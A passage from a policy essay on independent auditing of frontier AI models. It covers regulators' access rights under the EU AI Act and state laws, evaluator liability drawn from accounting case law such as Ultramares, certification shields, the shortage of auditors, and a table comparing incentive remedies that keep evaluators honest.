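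The European Commission has such a right under Article 92 of the EU AI Act. It can evaluate a general-purpose model when the documents it has received do not settle whether the developer complies with the law, or when it is investigating a risk that could affect the whole EU. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means, and appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since 2 August 2026.

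An expert the Commission appoints does not need the developer's approval to start or return, which removes much of the pressure that the Hugging Face investigators faced. But the AI Act mostly exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, so the Commission may have to wait until after release for the evidence it most wants.

The UK AI Security Institute has tested models before release, when a warning is most useful, but only under voluntary agreements. A developer can decline to offer the next model or limit access in less obvious ways. For example, if the institute normally gets four weeks with a model, the developer could give it one week next time and blame a tight release schedule. The institute would lose most of its testing time, though the developer would not have broken any promise.

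Officials who expect a harsh report to reduce their access to models have a reason to be tactful. An institute that governments created to test frontier models will struggle to justify its budget if developers stop supplying those models. Its officials may also worry that a harsh report on one company will make the others more cautious.

Legal powers do not remove all of a company's influence over its regulator. Technology companies have delayed products in Europe because of its rules, and a government that wants those products may prefer a quiet settlement to a fine. A regulator also has to know what to ask for. In the Hugging Face case, an official with full legal powers could still have missed the falsified records by requesting too small a sample.

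The best arrangement would combine the British timing with the European powers, giving a public body access to important models before release and during internal use, with a minimum testing period and a penalty for delay. Developers would reasonably want strict security in return. Illinois lets them forbid auditors from taking notes or copies, which protects secrets but makes it hard for anyone else to check their work. Keeping the auditor's records in a secure room at the developer's office would protect the secrets and let a second auditor see how the first reached its conclusion.

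### What an evaluator owes outsiders today

An evaluator that lies to a reader can face a fraud claim, but a careless one usually owes much less to people who did not hire it, at least when they lose only money. American courts developed this rule in cases about accountants.

In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), the accounting firm Touche, Niven had certified the balance sheet of a rubber importer, Fred Stern & Company. Touche, Niven supplied 32 numbered copies, knowing that Stern would show them to lenders. The balance sheet showed a net worth of about $1 million, but Stern was insolvent. Ultramares had lent Stern money relying on the certificate, and sued the accountants when Stern failed.

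Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that the accountants did not owe Ultramares a duty of care. Otherwise, he wrote, a careless slip could expose them to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class." But he allowed a fraud claim, holding that a jury could infer fraud if the accountants had no real basis for believing what they certified.

Later courts relaxed the rule in different ways. New York's highest court held in *Credit Alliance v. Arthur Andersen* (1985) that an outsider can sue an accountant for negligence if the accountant knew that this party would rely on the report for a particular purpose and did something to show it understood this. Many states follow a broader rule from the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law. That rule protects a limited group of people to whom the accountant knows its client will give the report.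 In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), California's Supreme Court adopted a version of it for negligent misrepresentation. A few courts went further and protected anyone whose reliance was foreseeable, but this remained a minority view.

Under these rules, if an AI evaluator sends a careless report to an insurer that is deciding whether to cover a developer, the insurer may have a claim. If the evaluator posts the same report on its website for millions of users, most of them probably do not. A law that requires publication could strengthen the users' claims, because they could argue that the audit was meant for their benefit. Illinois rules out private lawsuits under its Act but leaves existing rights under other laws intact.

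Physical injury may be different. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a Californian who had slipped in new shoes sued the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, which had given the shoes its seal of approval. An appeal court let her claim for negligent misrepresentation go ahead. Under the Restatement, someone who carelessly performs a service meant to protect others can also be liable, in certain circumstances, for the resulting physical harm. Someone hurt in an attack that used an AI model could try to base a claim on these rules, but would have to prove that a better evaluation would have prevented the attack.

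Evaluators can further reduce their liability by using the engagement letter to limit the client's damages to the fee and to state that nobody else may rely on the report. That statement does not automatically bind third parties, but it helps the evaluator show that the report was never meant for them. It usually offers no protection against fraud claims.

An evaluator could also ask the developer to cover any damages the evaluator has to pay. This would remove *L* from the condition and give the evaluator another reason to stay on good terms with its client, though the arrangement is tempting for a small nonprofit. The SEC does not regard an auditor as independent if the client agrees to protect it from the cost of its own negligence, and AI evaluators should follow the same rule.

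### Liability that small evaluators can bear

Illinois defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. METR's recent funding commitments come to about 7% of that sum. If courts held evaluators responsible for the full harm, most could not pay. Those with assets to lose would probably refuse the work, as the rating agencies did after the Dodd-Frank Act, and some that accepted it would fill their reports with warnings.

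The FRONTIER Act could encourage such warnings without imposing any damages. An IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected. It could keep the licence by showing that it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate fix, and that the failure occurred because the developer had not made that fix. An IVO that lists 200 possible weaknesses will find this defence easier to establish than one that names the five it considers serious, and this rule in the bill has no comparable penalty for false alarms.

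Brundage and colleagues recommend safe harbours (legal protection for people who meet set requirements) for evaluators doing good-faith safety research and auditing. They would limit the protection to auditors that follow established best practices, and they say it should not leave a gap in which nobody is liable.

This approach has a clear advantage over judging evaluators by results, because a careful evaluator would not be liable for missing an unforeseeable danger and so would have less reason to hedge every sentence. An evaluator that skipped its tests or hid a result would still be liable. But if a law fixed best practices too soon, evaluators could avoid liability by completing a checklist that everyone knew was out of date.

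Whether to protect evaluators from lawsuits by developers is also a separate question from whether to protect them from lawsuits by the public. Evaluators need protection from developers to publish bad news without fearing a ruinous lawsuit over confidentiality, but protection from the public removes a reason to be careful. A safe harbour could cover all good-faith disputes with developers and still let injured outsiders sue over reckless or dishonest work.

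Damages can change an evaluator's behaviour even when they are smaller than the harm. In the worked example, if an audit is required, evaluators are few, and exposure would drive away only a tenth of an evaluator's other clients, the chance of exposure must be at least 75% to keep the evaluator honest. Damages equal to the value of one client, which most evaluators could pay or insure against, lower that threshold to about 21%.

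Suspending an evaluator's licence can be effective even when the evaluator has too little money to pay damages, because it could no longer work for any developer that must use a licensed evaluator. To prevent a large consulting group from avoiding damages by using a subsidiary with few assets, the licensing body could require a guarantee from the parent company.

### Legal shields for certified developers

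Some proposals would use certification to protect the developer instead of the evaluator. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) includes an early draft of the bill that would have made courts presume that a developer had taken reasonable care with a model certified by a state-approved body, unless the injured person proved otherwise. Legislators removed the presumption, and the final law makes an audit relevant but not conclusive evidence. Connecticut took an intermediate approach, according to AI Frontiers, in which certification helps a developer in court but does not shield it completely.

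A shield gives developers a reason to buy audits that no law requires, and supporters can fairly say that voluntary demand would help the field grow. But it also raises *q*, because it gives a client a much stronger motive to leave an evaluator that honestly withholds a certificate. If a developer expects $100 million in claims and a certificate would cut that in half, the certificate is worth $50 million to the developer, whether or not the evaluator did good work.

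The people harmed may also bear the whole loss, because the certificate can defeat their claim against the developer while the rule in *Ultramares* or a contract disclaimer defeats their claim against the evaluator. A legislature that wanted to keep the developer's shield could avoid this by making the evaluator liable for reckless certification up to a fixed amount.

California's final wording is more promising than its first draft because it lets a court ask who performed the audit, what they saw and whether they followed a sensible method. If judges and juries can tell a respected evaluator's report from a cheap certificate, a developer with the report should do better in court, so the law may reward the credibility that DeAngelo expected clients to want.

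### Requiring audits before there are enough auditors

The first Illinois audits are due in 2028, a year before California's registry has to open. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, told MLex (2026) that "2027 is going to be the year of the AI audit". The supply of auditors will have to grow quickly for these audits to go well.

The number of people required is modest. Apollo Research's assessment at OpenAI took six people four months, or two person-years. An annual audit of that size at each of five developers would take ten person-years of work a year, and METR alone has nearly 50 staff. It will probably be harder to find enough senior people without ties to the developer and to agree on what the audit should involve. Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but most of this work has no generally accepted standard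 yet.

When demand for audits arrives before these standards, a developer can buy a weak audit. Illinois requires auditors to have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who understand frontier safety. A large general consulting firm could probably meet this requirement with a few specialists, then review documents quickly for much less than a team that tests the models would charge. Factories in Gujarat bought audits at prices too low to cover proper sampling, and AI developers would have the same reason to choose the cheaper offer if the law accepted both.

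A high standard creates the opposite problem, because perhaps only one or two evaluators would meet it. As the worked example showed, a scarce evaluator can resist pressure from a client, but the authorities may not dare to suspend it. The FRONTIER Act tries to avoid an early shortage by delaying the IVO requirement until a year after the Commerce Department first licenses an IVO with the capacity "to accept an engagement". Read literally, this provision would let one small IVO with room for one client start the one-year delay for every very large developer. A better trigger would be three or four licensed IVOs that could together serve all the developers and still cover for one another.

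The bill also lets an IVO subcontract parts of an assessment while remaining fully responsible for the report, including the subcontractor's work. This could be a sensible way to enlarge supply, because a specialist group such as SecureBio could assess biological risks without having to inspect a developer's finances and management.

Brundage and colleagues propose accreditation with several levels and separate endorsements for specialties, so that a new firm could start with narrow work before leading a full audit. They also want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, with power to withdraw accreditation. Either idea would help buyers tell evaluators apart if developers' current and former employees did not dominate the body that set the tests.

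Accreditation can also keep newcomers out. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) cites a state estimate that running an earlier version of the auditor programme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If 100 auditors registered and their fees covered the lower figure, each would pay $50,000 a year. A global consulting firm could easily afford this, but it could be half the salary of a junior researcher at a small nonprofit. Fees based on revenue would be fairer.

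Training new evaluators takes longer than registering them. They learn partly by working with real internal systems, which only developers can show them. A public body with its own right of access could offer placements to people from universities and other industries, such as aviation or nuclear safety. These recruits would know less about AI at first, but fewer of them would own shares in a frontier developer or have friends on its staff.

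That public body could also take over an audit when a private evaluator lost its licence, which would make the threat of suspension believable even in a small market. It could repeat part of an evaluation to check the first result. It would not need to match the private evaluators in size to do both well, but it would need to pay enough to keep its experts.

A second private auditor is another possibility. France requires companies that publish consolidated accounts to appoint two auditors, who share the work and sign a joint opinion. In AI, a second team would already know the developer's systems and could replace the first at short notice. But using two full teams on every audit would double the demand for scarce auditors, and if the developer chose both, it could side with the more agreeable one whenever they disagreed. Having the second team repeat a random fifth of the work would be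 much cheaper.

### Which combinations work

The worked example, in which the evaluator needed an impossible 115% chance of exposure, can show how these remedies interact. The figures below are again assumptions. "Lasting access" means the evaluator keeps its access even if a developer drops the evaluator, and damages equal the value of one client.

| Remedy | Main change | Exposure chance needed |
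| --- | --- | --- |
| More evaluators only | *q* and *f* both rise to 0.8 | 100% |
| Damages only | *L* = 1 | 77% |
| Audit requirement only, with few evaluators | *q* = 0.1, *r* = 0, *f* = 0.1 | 75% |
| Lasting access only | *A* = 0 | 65% |
| Independent assignment and lasting access, with few evaluators | *q* = 0.1, *r* = 0, *A* = 0, *f* = 0.1 | 25% |
| The same, with damages | *L* = 1 | 7% |
| The same, with enough replacements | *f* rises to 0.5 | 3% |

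Adding evaluators does little by itself because developers can use the extra choice to avoid strict ones. Once someone else assigns the work, having more evaluators makes it easier to replace one that has misreported. The order of these changes therefore matters, because enlarging supply while developers still choose may mostly add lenient evaluators.

The required figure is useful only when compared with the actual chance of exposure. If a second team repeats a fifth of all evaluations and notices a false report half the time, the chance of exposure is 10%, which is enough for the last two rows of the table but not for the others. Repeating half of the evaluations would raise the chance to 25%, just enough for independent assignment and lasting access without damages.

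Even under these combinations, a government can receive an honest report that a model is dangerous and do nothing. Better incentives for evaluators can't solve this problem. The Illinois Act penalizes failures to publish, report, audit or follow a framework, but it gives the state no express power to stop a release because an auditor found the framework inadequate.

Illinois could still try much of the combination by amending its Act, which already requires the audits. Legislators could let the state assign the auditors, protect employees who speak to them, and require a second team to repeat some of the work. The Illinois Emergency Management Agency, which administers the Act, would then need technical staff who could tell a good auditor from a bad one.
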